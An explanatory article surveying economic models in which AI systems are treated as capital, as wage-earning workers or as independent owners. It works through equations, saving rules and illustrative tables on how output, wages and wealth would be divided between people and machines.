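# Economic models in which AI agents own, save and consume

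## What it means to give an AI a budget

Economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe how output, wages and wealth change when machines can do work that people do now. Most of these models treat AI as a tool, or as a kind of capital that people own, so its earnings become people's income. In a smaller group of models, AI systems have their own income and can hold property, save, and spend on their own ends. The main question in those models is how much is left for people to consume.

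The second approach is still unusual. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for a handbook of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that economists had largely studied AI as an input that firms use in production. Much of the difference between the two kinds of model is in how they treat ownership and saving, so readers need some ordinary economics to follow the AI part.

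### Agents, endowments and budgets

An economic agent is anything in a model that has preferences, a budget and choices. Preferences rank outcomes, usually with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The budget starts from an endowment, which is what the agent owns at the start, such as its labour, land, machines or shares. The agent earns income from its endowment at market prices and divides it between consuming and saving.

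Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, write out the budget of a household in a standard model. Without taxes and transfers it is

c(t) + k(t+1) = w(t)·l(t) + (1 + r(t) − δ)·k(t)

The left side of the equation is the household's consumption c this year plus the capital k it carries into next year. The right side is the wage w times the labour l it sells, plus the capital it already holds and the rent r on that capital, minus the fraction δ that wears out. The equation would be the same for a machine that sold its services at the price w and held capital in its own name.

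An AI can have preferences without having a budget. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models a chatbot as a consultant to a human user. After training, the chatbot acts as though it were maximising implicit preferences, which may differ from the user's, and it often has information the user lacks. But the user can veto any action with real consequences, and the chatbot's payoff depends on the state of the world and the conversation, not on what the user does afterwards. The chatbot is an agent in the game-theoretic sense, but it has nothing to sell, save or spend, so the question of how output is divided between people and machines does not arise.

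Outside an economic model, an AI could hold its own budget only if the law allowed it. Hadfield and Koh describe one way to do this, which is to give AIs a legal personhood like that of corporations, so that an AI could sue and be sued in its own name. They point out that such an AI would need to control assets that a court could seize to pay damages.

An economic model can give an AI a budget without assuming that the AI is conscious. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, argues that machines can absorb resources without consciousness or a soul, as computer viruses already do. Absorption is his term for all the resources an entity uses up, whether they are called consumption, upkeep or investment. Corporations also own property and save, and economists can model them without settling whether they feel anything. The modeller decides separately whether an AI's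 welfare should count. Korinek and Lockwood's model, for example, includes an AI that pursues its own objective, but they give that objective no weight when they work out the best policy.

### Production and factor shares

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs, which economists call factors of production. Korinek and Lockwood use the common Cobb-Douglas form,

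Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and A the general level of productivity. When markets are competitive, each factor earns what one more unit of it would add to output. With this function, owners of capital then receive the fraction α of all income and workers receive 1 − α. These fractions are the capital share and the labour share. Korinek and Lockwood put the capital share today at about a third.

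If machines take over more and more of the work, α rises. At α = 1 labour drops out and the function becomes Y = AK, so output is proportional to capital. In this AK economy each additional machine adds as much as the one before, whereas in an ordinary economy it adds less, because the number of people to work with the machines stays the same. In the lecture notes *Endogenous Growth I*, Angeletos shows that capital in an AK economy earns A per unit however much of it there is, and that the wage is zero. Capital alone can therefore keep the economy growing for ever, provided its owners save enough.

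If machines can do everything that workers do, A can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*).

### Prices, ownership and efficiency

A general equilibrium is a set of prices at which all markets clear at once, given every agent's endowments and preferences. Every unit of income has to go to some agent, who spends or saves it. A model that leaves out who owns the land or the machines cannot be used to work out who gets rich when land or machine prices rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) makes this argument about economies in which AI makes most goods cheap while land, energy connections and specialised computing capacity stay scarce. Without a term for ownership, its model would describe demand for the scarce things but not who collects the rents on them.

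Economists usually first ask whether an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. If every agent always wants more of something, any general equilibrium of complete, competitive markets is Pareto efficient. This result is called the first welfare theorem, and it does not guarantee any particular distribution of goods among the agents.

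The condition is called local non-satiation, and it means that however much an agent has, some small change in its holdings would suit it better. Hammond (1997) shows in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* that without this condition, the equilibrium is only weakly efficient. No other feasible allocation would make every agent better off, but one might help some agents without making the others worse off. For instance, an agent that has all it wants may hold goods that others could use.

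The condition is usually harmless to assume for people, but whether it holds for an AI depends on what somebody has built. The proof uses only preferences and budgets, so it works whether the agents are people, machines or a mixture.

### How fast an owner's wealth grows

Ownership changes over time because agents save. Many of the models use logarithmic utility, for which the saving rule is very simple.

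An agent starts the year with wealth W, which includes the returns that have just come in, and has no other income. It consumes c and invests the rest. Next year it has R·(W − c), where R is the gross return, or the original dollar plus earnings for each dollar invested. Consuming c gives utility ln c, and the agent weights next year's utility by a discount factor β < 1. A more patient agent has a higher β.

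If the agent is already following its best plan, it cannot gain by shifting a little consumption from this year to the next. One unit less this year costs it 1/c(t) in utility. Invested, that unit becomes R units next year, and those are worth βR/c(t+1) today. The two must be equal, which gives

c(t+1) = βR·c(t)

Consumption grows by the factor βR each year. If the agent consumes a constant fraction of its wealth, its wealth must grow by βR too. Wealth grows by R times the fraction invested, so the agent must invest a fraction β of its wealth each year and consume the remaining 1 − β. With wealth of 100, a β of 0.96 and a return of 10 percent, it consumes 4, invests 96 and begins the next year with 105.6.

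Under logarithmic utility, the return R affects how fast the agent gets rich but not the fraction it saves. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the agent richer, so it can afford to consume more now, and the two effects cancel. In Angeletos's more general formula, the fraction saved is β^θ·R^(θ−1), where θ measures how readily the agent puts off consumption when saving pays better. At θ = 1 the formula reduces to β. A higher return raises the fraction saved if θ is above one and lowers it if θ is below one.

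In an AK economy, R equals 1 + A − δ, and the economy grows if βR is greater than one. Korinek and Lockwood apply the same rule to an AI that owns all the capital in such an economy. With a discount factor γ, the AI spends a fraction 1 − γ of gross output, including existing capital, on its own goals and reinvests the rest.

The rule in this form suits an agent that lives off its capital, but most people also have wages. *Guess and Verify with Log Utility*, a set of teaching notes, adds a steady yearly income y and an interest rate r. The solution treats the income as another asset, worth y/r, and the agent consumes the fraction 1 − β of its savings plus y/r. Someone with a good salary and few savings can therefore consume far more than 1 − β of their savings. If the salary disappears, they lose a large part of their wealth, even though their bank balance hasn't changed.

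### One economy under three ownership rules

AI appears in economic models in three main ways: as capital that people own, as a worker that keeps its wages, and as an independent owner. All three can describe the same machines doing the same work. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any country's data.

An economy produces 100 in a year. AI services earn 70 of this, and the machines need 50 of those 70 for upkeep, such as electricity, repairs and replacement chips. Human labour earns 10. Other capital, such as buildings and land, earns 20.

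| Ownership rule | People receive | AI systems receive | The upkeep of 50 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own everything | 50 | 0 | a cost of production |
| AI systems keep their earnings | 30 | 70 | AI consumption |
| AI systems keep their earnings and own half the other capital | 20 | 80 | AI consumption |

Under the first rule, people collect all 100 and pay the 50 for upkeep. Under the second, they receive their wages of 10 and the 20 from other capital. Under the third, they also lose half of that 20. The data centres run the same way in every row, using the same electricity and wearing out the same chips.

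Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build ownership into a single equation for the income of a country's people. Without taxes and transfers it reads

Income = (1 − ζK)·rK + wH + (1 − ζAI)·p·AI

The three terms are the earnings of capital, human work and AI services, where p is the price of AI services. Each ζ (zeta) is the fraction of a factor owned by somebody outside the population. The first rule in the table sets both fractions to zero, the second sets ζAI to one, and the third also sets ζK to one half. The equation leaves out upkeep, so under the first rule people still have to subtract the 50. Growiec and colleagues use the same fractions for foreign owners and autonomous AI, and observe that the local population is equally badly off whichever takes the gains.

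In the illustration, people receive 20 less under the second rule than under the first because AI services earn 20 more than their upkeep. Without that surplus, AI services would earn 50, output would be 80, and people would receive 30 under either rule. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes a case like this, in which machines earn only what it takes to maintain them. It can be read as an economy where the machines are "emancipated but broke" or as one where humans own everything, including the machines.

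The surplus also means the second rule may not last. An AI that has 20 left after upkeep can save it and buy assets. If the other capital returns 10 percent a year, that capital is worth 200, and AI systems that saved their whole surplus could buy half of it within five years, if people were willing to sell. The economy would then have moved to the third rule through ordinary purchases. The table holds total output at 100, which is reasonable for one year but much less so for twenty, because owners who save different amounts leave different amounts of capital for later years.

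### The share people consume and the amount they consume

If people consume all they receive, the human consumption share, the fraction of output that people consume, is 50, 30 and 20 percent under the three rules. These figures depend on how upkeep is counted. If it were treated as a cost under every rule, net output would be only 50, and the shares would be 100, 60 and 40 percent. The human share can therefore differ greatly between two models even when people have the same amount to live on in both.

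People's living standards depend on the size of output as well as their share of it. With a 20 percent share, they would consume more than the original 50 once output passed 250. If AI multiplied output by ten, they would consume 200.

Wages work the same way, since total wages are output multiplied by the labour share. Trammell and Korinek use the function Y = AK + BL, in which machines (K) and workers (L) are perfect substitutes, to show that the labour share can shrink without wages falling. As machines accumulate, the labour share, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero, but each worker still earns B. If workers earn 10 in total, their share is 10 percent when machines produce 90 and 0.1 percent when machines produce 9,990.

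Wages behave differently under other assumptions. Trammell and Korinek find that when machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly with output even as the labour share goes to zero. In one of their examples, better robots draw investment away from the equipment that human workers use, and wages fall unless that equipment improves fast enough to compensate.

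## The view that AI is capital people own

No AI system today owns anything in its own name. A data centre belongs to a company, the company belongs to its shareholders, and people receive the machines' earnings as profit, interest or salary. Most economists assume the same arrangement for far more capable AI, and the case for doing so is strong. Companies also hold property and make decisions, yet economists can usually trace their profits to human shareholders without losing anything important. If machines have no claims on output, people's incomes add up to the economy's total output, however much of the work machines do.

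If people own the AI, automation can make them poorer as a group only if it reduces output, and there is little reason to expect that. It can still make most people poorer, depending on who owns the machines and how much everyone else relies on wages.

### Complements and substitutes

When machines accumulate, labour's share of income can go up or down. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap one factor for the other. If the price of labour rises by 1 percent relative to capital, firms use σ percent more capital per worker. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. In a competitive economy with a constant σ,

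capital income / labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital earns a third of all income and then capital per worker doubles. With σ = 0.5, capital's share falls to 20 percent. With σ = 2, it rises to 41 percent, or to 83 percent if capital per worker grows a hundredfold instead. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the exponent is zero and the shares stay constant.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain the first case with hammers. When hammers are plentiful and there aren't enough hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. Capital accumulation has therefore pushed interest rates down and wages up for as long as production has needed workers. The essay reassesses economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth concentrates without end because the rich save more and earn higher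 returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because each unit of capital earned less as the rich accumulated more.

Their evidence on this point is good. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, as expected if labour was the scarce input. If machines had already been able to sustain growth by themselves, each technical advance would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

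Trammell and Patel use "full automation" for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good, or a close substitute for it. More machines would no longer require more workers, so capital's share of income would approach 1 as machines multiplied and the population stayed fixed. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high.

### Inequality among human owners

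Wealth is distributed much more unequally than income, so a shift in income from wages to capital raises inequality even if ownership stays the same. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would also rise to about 0.75.

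Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher because the capital that poorer people own should gain less. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Shares in companies should gain much more. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. From these figures, Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for public stock is above 0.9. Ownership of AI start-ups is even more concentrated, because founders and large investors hold most of the equity.

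The gap between rich and poor would eventually stop widening if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their wealth, earned the same return on it and suffered no shocks to it. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might then settle at 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But rich people have historically saved more than poor people, and they often earn higher returns.

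Small differences in patience and returns compound. Under the logarithmic saving rule, wealth grows each year by the discount factor times the gross return. If two families start out equally rich and live off their capital, one with a discount factor of 0.98 and a 12 percent return, the other with a discount factor of 0.96 and a 10 percent return, the first will be about 48 times as rich after a century. With equal returns, it would still be about eight times as rich because it is more patient. In an economy that needs workers, the first family's saving would lower returns and raise everyone's wages, but under full automation it has neither effect.

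The argument about returns is weaker than the one about saving. Trammell and Patel point out that some investments are open only to large investors, and that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They also grant that AI could make it easier to pool small savings or to value a private firm from outside. They doubt the gap in returns would vanish, but they do not estimate its size.

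Without wages, people would also lose their main way of catching up. Young people now build wealth by saving part of what they earn, and poor countries grow quickly by importing equipment for workers who had little of it. If neither were possible, a child's wealth would depend on what the parents passed on, and a country's income on the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income.

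### Hardware, software and human work

"Capital" in these arguments covers both the chips and the programs that run on them. Growiec and colleagues separate the two with a production function on two levels. Output Y comes from physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and from a cognitive input S. The cognitive input comes from human work H and AI software:

Y = (a·K^θ + (1−a)·S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below 0

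S = (b·H^ω + (1−b)·AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here a and b are fixed weights. The negative θ makes machines and thinking gross complements, so neither is much use without the other. The sign of ω (omega) decides whether AI needs people. Below zero, AI is a tool and human work stays essential. Between zero and one, AI can supply all the thinking by itself. In an intermediate stage, AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others. Growiec and colleagues derive where the shares of income end up in each case:

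| Stage | Physical capital | Human work | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool | a constant below 1 | the rest | 0 |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | a constant below 1 | the rest | 0 |
| AI does all essential tasks alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AI software's share of income eventually falls to zero in every row of the table. As long as some essential thinking needs people, software becomes plentiful while human work stays scarce, so the income goes to human work. Once AI can do everything, software can run on whatever hardware exists, so hardware is the scarce input. Software's share may rise sharply for a while before then, and because ownership of AI software is the most concentrated of all, inequality could temporarily exceed its eventual level.

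The last row holds only if the cognitive input keeps growing faster than the machines do. Elsewhere the paper assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case software would keep some of the income and human work would still receive none.

Growiec and colleagues use the same US Gini figures as Trammell and Patel, so their paper is not independent evidence of how unequal ownership is. They also assume that the distribution of capital among owners stays constant, so income inequality in their model rises only until it matches inequality in capital ownership. In Trammell and Patel's account, it keeps rising.

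### What happens to wages

When the labour share falls, the amount workers can buy may rise or fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as automation advances to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform every task that people can. In the model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Production requires all the tasks together.

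Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1−Φ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that lasts until machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91 percent. Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people have to do work that machines also do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

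Automation first raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, then lowers them by crowding people into fewer and fewer tasks. New capital counteracts the fall by making labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast saving adds capital compared with how fast automation spreads, and they can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with a fixed stock of capital, wages climb until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

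They simulate four futures. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth climbs to 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up.

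A fixed factor such as land or minerals makes the outlook worse. Each new machine has less of it to work with, so saving can no longer keep up with automation. When Korinek and Suh give such a factor 10 percent of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a conclusion that sounds more cheerful. He assumes that computing power, or compute, can eventually do any kind of work and that the supply of it grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, such as producing energy, because growth cannot continue without more of it. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, and from then on a person doing such work is worth the compute that he or she saves:

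wage = A × (compute needed to replicate the person's most demanding work)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. People in supplementary work earn less than this, since at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

Labour's share of income goes to zero because the wage has a ceiling and compute does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers can perform about 10^21, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The long-run limit may be 10^54 operations a second, compared with about 10^28 for eight billion brains at the top of the range.

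But total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce as people did before. They would earn the old wage there, so employers in a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to keep them from leaving. Particular groups can still lose. Wages adjust gradually if compute is the limiting factor, but if progress in algorithms is the limiting factor, workers' pay drops at once when the last of their tasks becomes automatable.

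Restrepo's wage floor and Korinek and Suh's wage collapse are compatible because they use different baselines. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with machines already able to do 61 percent of tasks. With their parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5 under full automation, the same wage an economy with no machines would pay. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, so the floor is what people could produce unaided. Someone whose pay today depends heavily on machines could lose much of it and still be above that floor.

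The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the AI-free zone needed land, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour.

### Saving for a claim on AI labour

If the owners of AI collect what workers used to earn, people who see this coming have a reason to become owners. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models that motive. On the day transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and households receive shares of the AI labour according to their wealth. Each household's share is proportional to

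(own capital / average capital)^λ

When λ (lambda) is zero, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. When λ is one, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more. When λ is two, a household twice as rich as another gets four times as much.

Capital now gives its owner a larger share in the division as well as the ordinary return. A loan gives only interest, so people will not lend unless interest rates are well above the return on capital. Maresca takes the probability of AI arriving in each year from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. With λ at one, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.9 percent using Cotra's forecasts and 16.3 percent using those of Metaculus. With λ at zero, it is about 3 percent using either.

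The households are identical, so they all save more and nobody's share changes. They all give up consumption for no gain, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, because households in the model start by saving about 80 percent of output, a rate Maresca calls extreme. The effect also depends on assuming that the amount of AI labour is fixed and people can only divide it. In Restrepo's model and in Trammell and Patel's essay, owners can build more, so a household that got no share at first could buy machines later.

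Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers the opposite difficulty, that the most valuable claims may not be for sale. A loop of AI agents wrote the paper, except for the preface, from Chen's specification. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less. Private AI equity would insure against this loss, but founders and early investors hold it. The household can buy only publicly traded AI stocks, and it bids up their price because they provide partial insurance. When the yearly chance of a leap is 1 percent, their price-dividend ratio is roughly double that of other stocks.

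### Whether labour's share would reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, but argues that Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that a rising share will reach 100 percent. The share could level off at 60 or 80 percent. It can reach 100 percent only if owners keep accumulating capital for ever, which they will do only if the return on one more machine always covers its loss of value and compensates savers for waiting.

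Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value in a year. If savers also want a 3 percent return, each machine has to earn 33 percent of its value a year, no matter how many machines already exist. He grants that robots able to build other robots cheaply would lower that requirement.

Nobody knows whether capital would produce enough, after depreciation, to sustain growth. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a unit of capital under full automation produces 0.5 units of output a year and loses 10 percent of its value. If it lost 30 percent, growth would slow from 18 percent to 8 percent a year. Growth would stop if each unit of capital also produced only 0.3 units of output. Albrecht also worries that scarce land would cause diminishing returns, but this would help workers less. Land would take a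 larger share of income, and wages fall rather than recover in Korinek and Suh's results with a factor in fixed supply.

Albrecht also argues that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for people, and that this would require people to have no comparative advantage in anything. Perfect substitution alone does not make labour worthless, since in Trammell and Korinek's example each worker's wage holds steady while labour's share disappears. Trammell and Patel make a related point, without naming Albrecht, in additions to their essay from January 2026. Full automation in their sense requires only that customers accept the machine-made alternative readily enough not to move their spending to the human-made one as machine goods become plentiful, so machines need not take every job.

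Customers might not accept it. Trammell takes up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and begins by making it stronger. Suppose people value machine-made goods K and human-made goods L according to

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Labour's share of spending rises with K, even though human-made goods can never add more than a tenth of what machine-made goods can. With L held at 1, labour receives 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then people have nearly all they want of what machines make, so they spend their money on human-made goods such as concerts.

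Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero. Concerts would have to compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural resources and beaches, and with things people want more of than their rivals have, such as weapons. Some people, including philanthropists, may never run out of uses for capital. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and a dull human performance takes up an evening that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. These are reasonable guesses about taste, and Trammell describes the arguments as varying in rigour. The concert example shows that technology alone does not guarantee a labour share of zero.

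This matters less for inequality among people than the argument might suggest, because a capital share of 80 percent would still leave most income with the owners of capital, and most people own little capital. Albrecht's separate objection, that taxing those owners would lower wages, is about the remedy for inequality.

### People as the only owners

In all these models, people receive all output by assumption. Korinek and Suh have one household that holds all the capital. Maresca divides the AI labour only among households. Growiec and colleagues let AI systems own capital only outside their main case, in a scenario with two economies side by side.

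In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists the premises they leave unstated: that people remain the main holders of capital, that they stay able to make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone goes on respecting property claims of any size. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to own a growing part of the world but do not consider that AI systems might.

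Trammell and Patel's own reasoning makes the omission important. They argue that wealth goes to whoever starts out rich, saves the most, takes the right amount of risk and can commit to doing so for a long time. An owner does not have to be human to meet any of these conditions, and they say AI systems may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. An AI that owned property would compound its wealth just as a patient family does. A model in which only people can own things excludes such an AI, so it cannot show whether people would remain the owners.

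## The view that AI is a worker who keeps its wages

Several economists have modelled AI systems as workers that sell their labour and spend the proceeds. Such a worker could start to buy property only if it earned more than its upkeep. Most of these economists conclude that it would have little left to save, because anyone who can run one AI can run many copies of it, and the copies would compete for the same work. This competition would also push down human wages for any work the copies can do.

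### Machine workers in a growth model

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds computers to an ordinary growth model in two ways:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, where L = H + U

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K. Labour is the sum of human work H and the work U of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while intelligent machines compete with them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also adds human and machine labour together in its production function.

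The economy uses its output for consumption C and for new capital:

Y = C + K′ + P·(M′ + U′)

A prime marks the yearly increase in a quantity. P is the price of a computer, which falls steadily at rate d, and I is the interest rate. Someone who buys a computer gives up interest of I·P a year, and the computer loses d·P a year in value. The computer is worth buying only if it earns at least (I + d)·P a year.

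While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. U is zero and the human wage is αY/H, so wages rise as long as output grows faster than the population. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a worker of either kind earns just what the machine costs:

wage = (I + d)·P

If the interest rate is constant, the wage then falls as fast as the price of computers. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years.

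Growth speeds up at the same time, because labour is now something that factories can make. With g_A for the growth rate of technology and n for that of the population, the economy grows at

before: (g_A + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

after: (g_A + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and the population growing by 1.5 percent. Growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

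The growth figure is much less secure than the predicted fall in wages, which requires only that machine workers can replace people and get cheaper every year. Hanson cited his own projection from past growth trends to show that such growth was not absurd. The projection's median date for the economy to start doubling every one to two years was around 2025. That date has passed, and world output still grows by a few percent a year.

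### When human wages rise and when they fall

In this simple version, machines become able to do every job at the same moment. Hanson also works out a gradual version, in which he ranks jobs by how many computers it takes to replace one person. Computers do the jobs up to some border b, and people do the rest. At the border, employers are indifferent between the two, so

human wage = a(b) × yearly cost of a computer

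where a(b) is the number of computers that one person is worth in the border job. As computers get cheaper, the border moves towards jobs in which people have a larger advantage. Wages rise if that advantage grows faster than the cost of a computer falls. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

The change could be quick. Suppose a person's advantage over a computer is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in about four years. Output per person would more than double in that time, but by Hanson's equations the human wage would fall by about a quarter.

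Wages can also keep rising if customers insist on human service, perhaps for status. In Hanson's example, output doubles every 27 months if these service jobs always receive 5 percent of it. Once people do only those jobs, their wages rise by nearly 30 percent a year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people might also keep a large advantage in work whose results are hard to measure. In the paper, pay for this work rises with the whole economy's productivity, while pay for easily measured work falls towards the cost of compute. But workers lose the premium as soon as someone finds a way to measure what they do.

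*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that walking and handling objects can take far more computation than mathematics. It adds this difference to Restrepo's model, in which compute eventually does all the work that growth depends on. If essential physical work takes enough compute to automate, people can keep doing it for a long time, and labour can keep a positive share of income. That share lasts for ever only if machines can never do the work or the supply of compute stops growing. Both papers describe conditions that would keep wages up, but neither establishes that those conditions will last.

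### What free copying does to AI wages

Hanson had already described the competition among copies in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). An upload, which he later called an "em", is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer is willing to be copied as long as each copy can earn some minimum income. Investors lend her the price of a new brain and body, and the copy repays them from its wages. Copying continues until lawyers' pay falls to her minimum.

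A few willing uploads are enough to produce this result. Other lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and many lawyers are now copies of one person. Investors would also look for capable uploads with the lowest minimum, since they are the most likely to repay. The minimum should therefore fall over time.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would have three parts: the cost of running the hardware, a share of the cost of training the original, and whatever extra it takes to get a second productive em to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and a hundred thousand copies share it, each copy has to earn back only $10. Talent would bring little extra pay, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else.

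AI has not developed through brain emulation, which Hanson thought the most likely route. His wage argument applies to any software that can do a job, but his claims about what ems would want do not. A designed AI might lack the dislike of poverty that an em inherits from a person, and its wage could then fall all the way to its upkeep.

The gain from all this extra work goes to the owners of resources that nobody can copy. In an example economy, N AI workers use a fixed amount of land and produce 100·√N. Under competition, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, about 50/√N, and needs 5 for upkeep.

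| AI workers | Output | Wage of each | All AI workers' income after upkeep | Rent to landowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 10 | 125 | 250 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 500 |

With 25 AI workers, each earns twice its upkeep, so making more copies is profitable. At 100, the AI workers have nothing left to save and the landowners' income has doubled. The 75 added copies would also cut the wage of a person doing the same work from 10 to 5, which is too little to live on if that person needs 8.

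The exponents in the 2001 model add up to 0.77, so if all labour and capital earn only what they add to output, 23 percent of output is left over. Hanson does not say who receives it. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the gains go to owners of real estate and of businesses that build, maintain or supply machines. A typical machine earns enough for a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, spare parts, electricity and a network connection.

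Hanson reaches the same conclusion whether the machines are slaves, free workers who rent their bodies, or free workers in debt. This follows from the 2001 equations, in which a machine that borrowed P to pay for its own hardware would owe its lenders exactly the (I + d)·P that an owner would have collected. The legal right to keep its wages would therefore be worth little to a machine that started with no capital.

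All of this assumes that copies compete with one another. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib reprinted in 2016, Hanson states two conditions: enough ems must be willing to be copied, and they must not have organised to avoid competing. A union of copies might be easier to run than a human union, since its members begin with the same mind.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent with a much better reputation than its rivals could take over a whole labour market, because one agent can take many jobs at once. Customers might then pay well above the cost of running it, and the agent or its owner would keep the difference. So copying AI agents freely brings their wages down to running costs only if rivals can also win customers.

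### Living on capital

People can do very well in Hanson's models even though wages fall. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, their income from it grows as fast as the economy. In the summary of *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins of a society whose workers earn close to subsistence.

How well a household does depends on what it owns when wages begin to fall. If wages halve every two years and income from capital doubles every 18 months, as in the 2001 example, a household that starts with an income of 80 from wages and 20 from capital has a total of about 90 after two years and 147 after four. One that starts with 99 from wages and 1 from capital has only about 28 after six years, and needs roughly ten years to get back to 100. To keep its share of the economy's capital, it would also have to reinvest much of its capital income throughout, which would be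 hard when its total income had fallen by almost three quarters.

Hanson recognised the problem in 1994 and argued that most people would gain if they held roughly the same mix of assets as the whole economy, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if enough of the uploads' wages went to repay those loans. He advised readers to diversify, and even to look for ways to sell part of their future wages. People's holdings today are far from that mix.

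### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists object that people will always have something to sell. Someone who is worse than an AI at everything still has a comparative advantage in some work, meaning that they give up less other output by doing it than the AI would. Both sides gain if each does more of the work in which it has a comparative advantage.

The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee any minimum wage. In Pethokoukis's *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022), Korinek answers that the terms of the exchange may be too poor for people to make a living from it.

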